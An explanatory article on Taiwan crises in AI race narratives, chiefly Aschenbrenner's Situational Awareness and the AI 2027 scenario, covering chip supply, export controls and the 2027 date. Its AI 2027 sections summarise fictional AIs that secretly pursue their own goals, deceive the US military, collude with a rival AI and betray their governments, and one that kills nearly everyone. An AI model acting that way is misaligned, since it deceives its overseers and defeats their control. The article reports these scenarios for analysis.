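# Taiwan crises in AGI race narratives, from Situational Awareness to AI 2027 and after

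## Why Taiwan appears in stories about an AI race

Since 2024, writers on artificial intelligence have published scenarios, forecasts and strategy essays about a race between the United States and China to build AI that outperforms people. Many of these race narratives include a crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims and whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China blockades or invades the island in some of them, and considers an attack but holds back in others. The plots depend on a few ideas about AI, how the chip industry developed, and the year 2027, which American officials had linked to Chinese military planning well before the narratives appeared.

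### What the two sides are racing toward

The race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work a skilled person can. The stage after that is superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. Neither term has a precise definition, so two forecasters who give different years for AGI may just be using different definitions.

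In most of these stories, an intelligence explosion comes between the two. AI research is mental work, such as thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Once AI systems do most of it, a company can run thousands of copies around the clock. The copies produce a better system, which takes over the research and speeds it up again. Much depends on how fast this loop runs. If it is fast, a lead of a few months at the start becomes a gap that the slower side cannot close. That is why characters in race narratives treat a six-month delay as a matter of national survival, and why some of them can see a war over chip factories as a sensible move.

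Computing power, or compute, matters at each stage. Training a more capable system takes more of it, and training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the deep-learning era, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains. A trained system then needs chips to run on, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and in a laboratory with a million of them and too few chips, most would be waiting to run experiments.

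Compute has a stock (the chips installed) and a flow (the new chips arriving). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of its 2026 AI Index, puts the world's AI chip capacity at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s in early 2022 and 17.07 million at the end of 2025. That is a doubling every five or six months, though the tiny starting base inflates the average growth rate. At that pace, about half of all AI compute is less than six months old. If a war halted the flow, the installed chips would keep running, but the growth that AGI forecasts assume would end.

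### Why the chips come from Taiwan

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips, and mostly Asian firms manufacture them, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) explains. This split began in 1987 with the founding of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design. A chip factory, or fab, costs tens of billions of dollars. The Stimson Center notes that leaving this expense to TSMC let companies like Nvidia spend the money on research and design instead.

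A leading AI chip has three essential parts, according to the research group Epoch AI: a logic die, which is the processor; stacks of high-bandwidth memory; and the advanced packaging that binds them together. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication, and *Artificial Intelligence* puts its share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC makes the logic die about sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before.

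Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Packaging and memory were the bottlenecks that year, which complicates the usual picture of a fight over the fabs. If the fabs survived a conflict but the packaging plants were destroyed, there would still be a severe shortage of AI chips.

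Published figures for Taiwan's share of chipmaking measure different things. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, which includes far more than AI chips, reached 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data reported by Focus Taiwan. For the most advanced logic chips, Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts the share physically made on the island at about 90 percent, which is still a reasonable estimate for late 2026. The often-repeated figure of 92 percent, which also appears in *Artificial Intelligence*, comes from a 2021 source and is a poor guide to the present. TSMC now also makes chips in the United States, and the Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 percent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, so the company's share and the island's share will diverge.

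Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that considers how easily inspectors could monitor chip production. Having so few plants makes production easier to inspect, but it also makes it easier to target in a military attack.

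Taiwanese leaders have long presented this concentration as protection. Former president Tsai Ing-wen wrote in 2021 of a "silicon shield." King's College London's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* recounts the argument that an invasion would damage the world economy so badly that Taiwan's allies would have to come to its aid. The shield deters Beijing to the extent that China would also suffer from losing the chips, but American policy has been reducing China's access to them.

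### What export controls do

US export controls limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls apply to chips made in Taiwan because American companies design those chips and American technology goes into making them.

Until January 2026, the US Commerce Department reviewed applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) switched to case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents and kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips. Shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. The exporter must also certify that Chinese orders will not divert foundry capacity from American ones, which in practice gives US buyers priority on TSMC's production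 lines.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the department's interim rule of November 2026, which is meant to stop companies based in China and other embargoed states from training advanced models on American chips in third-country data centers. Exporters now need licenses to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. The narratives of 2024 and 2025 predate both rules and were written when limits on H200-class chips were stricter than they are now.

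Under export controls, American AI companies can freely use Taiwan's fabs while Chinese companies mostly cannot, and this is the central asymmetry in the race narratives. A Chinese official might conclude that China would lose less than the United States if the fabs stopped. Whether it would depends on how many chips China can make or buy without them.

### Four kinds of crisis

A quarantine is Chinese inspection or control of ships and aircraft serving Taiwan, presented as law enforcement. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an operation led by the coast guard and meant to show that Beijing sets the terms of traffic rather than to seal off the island. Saxena (2026), in *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question*, notes that the Chinese coast guard has increasingly practiced such inspections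 on a small scale since 2024 around Kinmen and Matsu, outlying islands that Taiwan governs. A larger operation would involve boarding ships bound for the port of Kaohsiung and delaying selected energy cargoes. Taiwan imports 95 to 97 percent of its energy, so a prolonged quarantine could deprive the fabs of electricity without anyone firing at them.

A blockade cuts off Taiwan's sea and air traffic by military force. The armed forces lead it with support from the coast guard, while in a quarantine those roles are reversed. CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* treats a blockade as highly violent. Chinese military writing pairs it with a "joint firepower strike", a campaign of missile and air attacks on command posts, airbases and radars that could accompany or follow a blockade.

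In an invasion, China would land troops to take the island. Saxena assesses that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can already land on the west coast beaches but would find it harder to keep several divisions supplied there. That would require at least one of four ports (Taipei, Kaohsiung, Keelung and Taichung), which Taiwan's defenders are preparing to hold or wreck.

Missiles could hit the fabs by accident during an invasion, or China could strike them deliberately to deprive American companies of chips. Taiwan or the United States could also destroy or disable them to keep China from using them.

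The differences matter because foreign governments would respond differently to each option. In a CSIS survey, only 13 percent of American experts and 9 percent of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* (2025), which reports war games by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds subversion to the list and judges that Xi Jinping probably prefers to wear Taiwan down gradually. It suggests that if he wanted to move faster, he would favor steps short of war. An AI narrative that goes straight to invasion therefore skips the options that many specialists consider more likely.

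### Where the year 2027 comes from

The date began in Beijing as a deadline for military modernization. In October 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee set a "centenary goal of army building" for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary. A month later, a defense ministry spokesman said the goal meant better equipment, organization and training, and a greater ability to defend China's sovereignty. Shen Ming-shih, a Taiwanese defense scholar whose brief from that autumn Saxena cites, argued that the Party needed a new target because the deadline for its previous one, mechanization by 2020, was approaching.

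People in Washington came to treat 2027 as the date of a possible war. On March 9, 2021, Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Dan Sullivan asked how Xi's recent aggressiveness affected his timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson replied that Taiwan was clearly among China's ambitions and that he thought the threat was manifest "during this decade, in fact, in the next six years." He didn't name a year in that answer; 2027 comes from adding six to 2021. A few minutes earlier, he and Sullivan had been making the case for $4.6 billion in funding for Pacific deterrence. General Mark Milley later told Congress that Davidson's assessment was apparently based on a speech in which Xi told the military to be capable of seizing Taiwan by 2027 instead of 2035. Nobody has released the text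 of that speech. The run-up to a possible Chinese move on the island is now often called the "Davidson window", according to Axios' *Taiwan 2027*.

CIA director William Burns supported the claim at Georgetown University on February 2, 2023, saying that the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the military to be ready to invade by 2027. Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023) quotes him as adding that this "does not mean that he's decided to conduct an invasion in 2027", or in any other year. Later that month he told a television interviewer that China appeared unsure it could take the island, according to DW.

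People who repeated Burns's statement tended to drop its second half, but official assessments since then have kept both halves. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that Beijing expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, in a passage reproduced by Small Wars Journal. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) includes the qualifier "if so ordered" when describing the underlying directive. On March 18, 2026, the US intelligence agencies assessed that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, as Army Times reported in *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, observes that this contradicts a widespread interpretation of Burns's statement. The assessment is nonetheless consistent with the statement itself. In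 the accompanying testimony, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) told senators that China is building the ability to seize Taiwan by force but probably prefers to get the island without a conflict.

A readiness target sets out what an army must be able to do and by when. Before deciding to invade, China's leaders would also have to judge that the attempt would succeed, that waiting would be worse, and that the consequences would be bearable. The same intelligence assessment found that Chinese officials see an amphibious landing as extremely challenging, with a high risk of failure. In 2021 Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, who was seeking a budget of about $9 billion at the time, said that China would be capable of a full-scale invasion by 2025. His claim was about capability, so the fact that no invasion came that year does not prove him wrong. The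 target still matters because after 2027 a Chinese leader may have an option that his predecessors lacked. The March 2026 assessment describes current plans, which can change.

The PLA's 2027 date has nothing to do with AGI. The nearest link is that its aims for that year include "intelligentization", its word for bringing AI into its forces. Shen thought China might well miss that aim for lack of semiconductors. Forecasters arrived at 2027 as a possible year for AGI separately, from trends in AI capability and compute. The coincidence makes it easy to write a plot in which the decisive year in AI is also the decisive year in the Taiwan Strait.

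### The narratives and what each kind claims

The relevant narratives are those in which the race drives events and somebody attacks Taiwan, blockades it or seriously considers doing so. The two most widely read are *Situational Awareness*, a strategy essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, and *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. Others include strategy essays, scenarios that individual writers have posted online, and tabletop exercises, in which people act for governments and companies as a crisis develops. They are worth comparing because they share a premise but disagree about Taiwan, and because readers often mistake them all for predictions.

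A forecast scenario describes a sequence of dated events, which is useful because readers can check them as the dates pass. But at least one event in a long sequence will almost certainly turn out wrong, so it makes more sense to ask how likely each event is than whether the whole scenario will come true. A scenario's authors may leave out an invasion of Taiwan and still think one fairly probable.

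Strategy essays use a Taiwan crisis to argue for a policy. The crisis must be possible and dangerous enough to justify acting now, but the author has little need to say how probable it is. Davidson's testimony was somewhat similar because it combined a warning with a budget request. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 essay by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is also a strategy essay of this kind. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrent in which each power threatens to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance.

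Amateur scenario writers claim less. They usually want to show that a course of events is coherent, and they can follow branches that better-known authors cut short. A consistent story is weak evidence that its events will happen, but it can reveal an assumption that is hard to see in a more cautious forecast.

A tabletop exercise shows what a particular group of people did with a particular briefing and set of rules. It is mainly useful for finding surprising moves. It cannot show what Xi would do, since the person playing him is usually a Western researcher, and a single run is weak evidence of how likely any outcome is.

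The same five questions apply to all of these stories. The first is whether Beijing, Washington, or an AI company with government backing acts first. The second is whether that happens before AGI, during an intelligence explosion, or after one side has already pulled ahead. The third is the motive, which matters as much as the timing. China might attack to unify the country, which is an old aim, or because it fears losing the AI race. An attack driven by that fear would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The fourth is how much compute each side has when the crisis starts and how much it can still get once the crisis is under way. The fifth is what Washington does. The long-standing American policy of "strategic ambiguity" deliberately leaves this open, so every author has to make up an answer.

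## Situational Awareness: a Taiwan war as the setting for the final stage of the race

*Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay of June 2024, mentions Taiwan in only a few lines, at the end of the chapter where he argues that the United States must beat China to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner was then starting an investment firm that would bet on AGI arriving within the decade. He expected AGI in about 2027, an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

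Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological edge that let an American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in 1991 while losing 292 of its own troops. He thought it might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains differing views on whether AGI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. If AGI would not overturn the nuclear balance, falling behind in AI is much less frightening, and there is less reason to start a war over it.

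### The Taiwan passage

Aschenbrenner begins with existing dangers: Russia's war in Eastern Europe, fighting in the Middle East, and a Chinese Communist Party that sees taking Taiwan as its "destiny". He predicts that adding the AGI race to these will create one of the most unstable international situations ever. He notes an "eerie convergence" between the expected dates of AGI and of an invasion of Taiwan, both around 2027. He compares Taiwan to Berlin in 1960, if most of the world's uranium had been there. He ends the chapter by warning of "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war.

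Aschenbrenner (2024) cites a March 2024 Bloomberg report for the invasion date. In it, American officials said China was on track to be *ready* to invade by 2027. He keeps the word "ready" in a parenthesis but calls the dates "invasion timelines", which makes a judgment about capability sound like a schedule. He adds that the convergence will "only heighten" as the world wakes up to AGI, presumably meaning that the race will make an attack more likely, but he doesn't explain how.

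The uranium comparison came up again that month on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where Aschenbrenner pointed out that Berlin had nearly caused a nuclear war several times even without the uranium. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, brought up Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves had planned for the United States to buy the rights to every uranium deposit in the world, because nobody in Washington realized how common uranium was. The Soviet Union had huge deposits of its own. Neither man pursued the point, but it weakens the analogy. Berlin's uranium would have been worth a war only if Moscow had no other source, and Aschenbrenner argues elsewhere in Situational Awareness that China can make its own AI chips.

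He returns to the uranium comparison in a much calmer tone in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, his chapter on computing power. Making chips abroad, he writes, is like having uranium deposits abroad, while putting AGI data centers abroad is like building and storing the bombs there. He describes American efforts to bring chipmaking home as insurance for "the Taiwan contingency". He would rather concentrate on data centers at home and encourage new fabs in Japan and South Korea, where he thinks construction goes better. In *The Project*, the chapter where he predicts a government-led AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, he lists Japan and South Korea as partners for the chip supply chain and leaves Taiwan out.

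Taiwan seems to have deserved more attention, given Aschenbrenner's own estimates. He estimated that AI chips used 5 to 10 percent of TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024. He expected them to need the equivalent of about 25 percent of 2024 capacity in 2026, all of it in 2028 and four times as much in 2030. American dependence on Taiwan would therefore rise steeply in the same years when he thought an invasion was most likely.

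How much a war would set back the American effort depends on how many chips AGI needs. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough, and that the AI chips made in 2024 alone could almost fill one several times that price if a single buyer had them all. The trillion-dollar cluster, which he envisioned mainly for superintelligence, would take about a year of TSMC's entire leading-edge output. On these figures, a war in 2027 might come too late to prevent American AGI but could still delay superintelligence. By the end of 2025, the world already had well over the 10 million H100-equivalents he estimated for the largest cluster of 2028, although they were divided among many companies.

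### Why China might attack

The clearest motive for an attack on Taiwan itself is "destiny", meaning unification. A war over unification could start at any point in the race, including before either government cares about AGI. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* makes this case and criticizes most AI forecasters for assuming that a conflict with China would largely be about AI. It cites the prediction market Manifold, which put the odds of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The first figure looks high compared with the American intelligence assessment of March 2026.

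Aschenbrenner discusses the fear of falling permanently behind in a footnote. He reasons that whoever reaches superintelligence first will need some time to turn it into a physical advantage, such as drone swarms or impenetrable missile defenses. Until then, the side that is behind has "a big incentive" to disable the leader's clusters. He wants those clusters built in the United States, in which case a Chinese attack on them would hit American data centers and could leave Taiwan alone. The attack would also come later than 2027, because on his schedule there would be no superintelligence cluster to destroy until 2029 or 2030.

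Situational Awareness also warns that China might make "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage Western projects once it sees that it is losing. These could include bombing the fabs, though the passage does not mention them.

On the podcast, Patel asked Aschenbrenner why China wouldn't just invade Taiwan, given that the United States needs Taiwan's chips and that an American superintelligence is Beijing's worst case. Aschenbrenner first discussed attacks on data centers, then brought up the "terrible twenties", the late 2020s, when American naval capacity will be at a low and China wants its own forces ready. He said this made an invasion look "appealing", though perhaps not for the chips, because someone could disable the chipmaking machines remotely. This argument is about military opportunity and would hold even without AI. He did not address Patel's suggestion that fear of losing the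 race could drive China to start a preventive war.

Aschenbrenner gives no sequence of events for any of this. He doesn't discuss a quarantine or a blockade, or say whether American forces would defend the island. He told Patel that Washington would probably have to protect data centers by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy had protected West Berlin, and he called this "a terrible option". He also compares Taiwan to Berlin, but he doesn't describe a nuclear threat to protect it.

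### Why he thinks China can compete

Aschenbrenner thought Americans were complacent about China. He argued that China was still in the race despite export controls, because its factories could already make chips on a 7-nanometer process. That was two generations behind TSMC's best at the time, but Nvidia had used the same class of process for the A100, the chip OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4 on. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered between a third and half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip.

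Aschenbrenner thought China could bear the extra cost. Manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5 percent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore at most 3 percent of the data center's cost, and tripling it would add about 6 percent to the total. Even a tenfold increase would add about 27 percent.

Even if China can afford enough AI chips, it may not be able to make them, and *Situational Awareness* acknowledged that the quantity it could produce was "a critical open question". It also noted that Chinese AI chips still depended on Western memory. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* adds that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the Ascend chips, depends on lithography machines built in the West.

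He thought electricity was the tighter limit. A trillion-dollar cluster would draw about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, so he expected that China could outbuild it.

Aschenbrenner thought China could steal the remaining ingredient, better algorithms. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that weak protection of these secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. He estimated that the secrets would be worth at least a tenfold increase in computing power to China, and guessed that export controls roughly tripled Chinese companies' compute costs. If those estimates are roughly right, Beijing would gain more from a good espionage campaign than from the end of export controls, and would run far less risk than it would by invading Taiwan.

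### What China would gain from Taiwan's fabs

If China can reach superintelligence with its own chips, plentiful electricity and stolen algorithms, it has little need to capture TSMC. But it could still gain by cutting the United States off from TSMC's fabs, because American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips while Chinese companies, on Aschenbrenner's premises, would be largely unaffected.

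The kind of attack to expect depends on whether China wants to use the fabs or deny them to America. To use them, China would have to land an army, capture them intact and keep foreign suppliers cooperating. It could deny them to America by firing missiles at them or cutting off the island's fuel, and it would get the same result if Taiwan or the United States wrecked them first. The remote shut-off that Aschenbrenner mentioned might discourage China only if it wanted to run the machines.

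Denial would also have limits, because China could fight a war over the fabs and still face a dangerous rival. American companies would keep the chips they already had, and they would still have better algorithms unless China had stolen them. Aschenbrenner told Patel that a three-to-one advantage in compute "is not that great of a ratio", because the weaker side could still run tens of millions of AI scientists and invent terrible weapons. He was talking about Middle Eastern governments seizing data centers, but the same point applies to an America that had lost its chip supply.

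His premise that China could manage without Taiwan was also weaker than he made it sound. According to a talk published by AI Engineer, China obtained enough silicon for about 2.9 million AI chips from TSMC, though that supply has allegedly since stopped. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 strategy report, counts China as a genuine competitor with access to chips "for now". It also warns that moving AI chip fabrication and packaging out of Taiwan will take years. As long as the United States and China both rely on the island, destroying the fabs would hurt both, and the silicon-shield argument keeps some force.

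### A two-year lead, then a deal

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies get about two years ahead by locking down the AI companies' secrets and building the largest clusters at home. He argues that the side ahead could use six months of a two-year lead to check that its systems were under control, but that with a lead of only two months, neither side could risk slowing down for safety.

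Once both governments saw that America would win, Washington would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation. On the podcast he added a cap on China's share of the world's compute, which AI systems would help enforce. He expects Beijing to accept because it would know it had lost the race, and he presents the offer partly as a way to prevent a desperate attack.

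The deal's weak point is its timing. China has no reason to accept until it sees that it is losing, and Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that this is when it has the most reason to attack. An early offer might help, but he wants to wait until the outcome is clear. He also leaves Taiwan out of the terms. Beijing regards the island as an internal affair, so a promise of noninterference could mean abandoning it. If the promise excludes Taiwan, the deal leaves the oldest cause of war unresolved.

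Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty before that point as "fanciful". He says nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads and gained little by secretly building more, whereas near the threshold of superintelligence, cheating for three months might win everything. Patel suggested that cheating would be hard to hide, since a 100-gigawatt data center is visible from space and an opponent could destroy it with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner saw that vulnerability as another reason to fear a first strike. Much of the disagreement over cooperation is about this vulnerability, which makes an agreement enforceable but also makes a surprise attack tempting.

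### Criticism

The most serious published objection is that the essay helps to create the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". It draws on Nathan Sears's finding that attempts to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all of humanity tended to fail when great powers treated them as matters of national survival instead. The post also argues that Aschenbrenner is too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic that AGI will not lead to nuclear war.

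Word counts measure only what a writer emphasizes, and Sears's cases include successes, such as the ozone hole, where much less military power was at stake. The objection is still strong for Taiwan, because Beijing's reasons for a preventive attack would depend on what it believed about American AI, and Aschenbrenner told a large audience that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance".

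Aschenbrenner had already answered part of this criticism on the podcast. He said his account of the rivalry was "primarily descriptive" and that cooperation would break down because the gains from cheating were too great. He knew that people in China would read the essay and called publishing it "a tough trade-off", but he went ahead because he thought AGI was no longer a secret and Americans needed to wake up to it. He thereby conceded the critic's premise that such writing can influence Beijing.

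Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, instead questions the timetable, arguing that the claim that AGI is imminent rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI comes well after 2027, the "eerie convergence" disappears and there is more time for diplomacy, although China's reasons for wanting Taiwan stay the same.

Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions against events up to May 2026. The electricity forecast had held up well. But the AI companies had not merged into a national project, no coalition of democracies had formed to build AGI, and Washington had loosened its export controls.

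## AI 2027: an attack on Taiwan is considered but not carried out

Aschenbrenner could warn of a war over Taiwan without saying how it would start. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) took on the harder task of describing events month by month in *AI 2027*. They repeatedly asked what would happen next, and restarted the whole draft many times. In mid-2026 and again in August 2027, Chinese officials in the finished story discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. China considers war again that December in one of the two endings, but doesn't attack in either.

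The story follows two fictional AI companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems, called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, to speed up research on the next. In the ending the authors wrote first, this leads to superintelligence in December 2027.

### Mid-2026: a blockade among other options

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. AI 2027 puts China's stock at the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100s, twice what it had a year earlier. That implies a world total of about 25 million, which looks reasonable given Stanford HAI's count of 17 million at the end of 2025.

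Much of the computing power China added that year came from Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Of the 1.5 million new H100-equivalents, 450,000 come from smuggled Nvidia chips, 250,000 from legal imports, and 800,000 from Huawei. AI 2027 counts the Huawei chips as Chinese production, but its authors later wrote that these used TSMC wafers too.

In AI 2027, China's leader, identified only as the General Secretary, has so far preferred factories to software. He now commits to AI and starts to nationalize research, so that Chinese companies pool their ideas, data and chips under DeepCent. More than 80 percent of new chips go to a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Other Party members discuss "extreme measures to neutralize the West's chip advantage", and AI 2027 lists a blockade of Taiwan and a full invasion, each with a question mark.

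The purpose of a blockade or invasion would be to deny chips to American companies. In this passage, AI 2027 does not mention unification, or that a blockade would also cut off much of China's own chip supply. No one proposes a quarantine, although it would be the easiest of the three operations to start and call off.

AI 2027 gives more space to a less drastic plan, in which Chinese intelligence agencies would steal OpenBrain's model weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. The agencies think they may be able to steal weights only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

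### February 2027: the theft of Agent-2

In the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, China holds off on attacking Taiwan and steals Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4 percent of the model's weights file from each of roughly 25 servers, finishing in under two hours.

OpenBrain detects the transfer, and the President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then 40 percent of China's AI compute is in the Tianwan zone, which has no outside network connections, and the attacks do little immediate damage. Both governments then "signal seriousness by repositioning military assets around Taiwan."

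Taiwan had nothing to do with the theft, so sending forces there makes sense only if both governments already think of the island as the place where a war between them would begin. AI 2027 does not say which forces move, how close they come to each other or when they leave, and its next chapter moves on to algorithms. In a real crisis, such a deployment would be dangerous even if neither side wanted a war, because ships and aircraft operating close together can collide, or their crews can misread each other.

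A footnote from the same month mentions Taiwan in passing. AI has just risen from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. First place always goes to the current crisis, and AI 2027 suggests "maybe an arms buildup around Taiwan", a new war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home. AI 2027 evidently treats trouble over Taiwan as plausible in early 2027 with or without an AI race.

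### August 2027: the hawks' argument

The stolen weights help China less than it had hoped, because it lacks the chips to make full use of them. By August, AI systems make OpenBrain's algorithmic research 25 times as fast as it would be without them. DeepCent, which is two months behind, gets a tenfold speedup from its own systems. China has 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 20 percent for OpenBrain and 70 percent for all American companies. The White House has also tightened export controls and caught China's last spy inside OpenBrain, so the gap will probably grow.

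Chinese leaders now discuss their options more urgently than the Americans do. Doves want to try stealing model weights again, perhaps by physically getting into a data center. Hawks "urge action against Taiwan", because TSMC still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success.

AI 2027 does not say why the hawks lose the argument, but its timetable suggests a reason. In the race ending, superintelligence is only four months away. Given the eight-week lag between packaging and shipping, chips that had already left Taiwan would keep reaching American data centers into the autumn. OpenBrain's progress in these months also comes mostly from better algorithms, which its AIs discover using chips it already has. Losing TSMC in August would hurt OpenBrain, which is short of compute for experiments, but would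 probably not stop it in time.

A blockade in mid-2026 would have deprived the United States of nearly a year and a half of new chips before superintelligence, but in the scenario the General Secretary had only just decided by then that AI mattered. Preventive war is generally difficult in a fast intelligence explosion because by the time a government is frightened enough to attack a chip factory, its rival may already have installed the chips it needs.

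### The race ending: no attack and a false peace

The story splits in October 2027, after a whistleblower reveals that researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against the company. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it. DeepCent is still only two months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if it slows down.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that advanced AI could let the United States easily bring about regime change in China, and Chinese researchers have given him reason to fear that the AIs are out of control. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees.

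AI 2027 does not describe the General Secretary considering a war at this point, and Taiwan does not appear again in this ending. Yet this is when fear of losing the race should be most likely to drive China to attack Taiwan, because he expects that his government may not survive and has just failed to get a treaty.

Both countries spend 2028 building weapons instead. Agent-5, which is secretly pursuing its own goals, persuades the American military that China is preparing terrifying new weapons, and China's AIs make the same argument to Beijing about the United States. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which they believe will serve both countries. The agreement is really a bargain between the American and Chinese AIs to avoid fighting each other. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

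AI 2027's account of how humans lose control assumes several more years of undisturbed industry, with growing numbers of chips and robots through 2028 and 2029. A war that destroyed the fabs would have interrupted this plot. AI 2027 says it was not written to reach any particular ending, so a war was probably not left out just to protect the story.

### The slowdown ending: a reason for war and no war

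In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the two countries' AIs are about equally capable.

China is still losing the competition for compute. The President has used the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to effectively shut down the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world total from 20 to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's share. AIs now do all the AI research in both countries, so China can no longer count on brilliant human researchers to make up for a shortage of chips.

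China wants a mutual slowdown, and its leaders "are considering going to war if they can't get it". AI 2027 adds that they were "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". The word "anyway" implies that China was preparing for reasons other than the AI race, presumably unification. On this reading, fear of American AI might determine when it acts. This is the only mention of actual preparations in AI 2027. A footnote cites the MAIM proposal, though that is about sabotage rather than invasion.

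Diplomats then consider a pause, a joint international project, an inspection agency, war, and doing nothing. Neither government wants to appear to give in or fully trusts the technology for checking that the other is complying. They end up doing nothing. Washington tightens export controls again and requires location tracking on all chips.

China has threatened to consider war if it cannot get a slowdown, has not got one, and is already preparing to invade, yet it does not attack. AI 2027 does not explain why, and this is the weakest point in its treatment of Taiwan. The scenario could have given China a reason to hold back, such as doubt that a landing would succeed, dependence on TSMC's wafers, or hope that DeepCent would catch up.

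The threat of war comes up again in February 2028, when the President asks OpenBrain's newest AI for advice. It warns that racing for military superiority could lead China to start a war, possibly a nuclear one, and notes that Beijing is already making vague threats. He decides to race anyway, reasoning that China may not fight and that, if it does, "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear."

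AIs again arrange the deal, in July 2028. The American system is loyal this time, but the Chinese one betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The public version of the deal is a peace treaty that both countries enforce by replacing their AI chips. In August, chip fabs switch to making tamper-evident chips that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty. AI 2027 does not say whether the fabs in Taiwan are among them.

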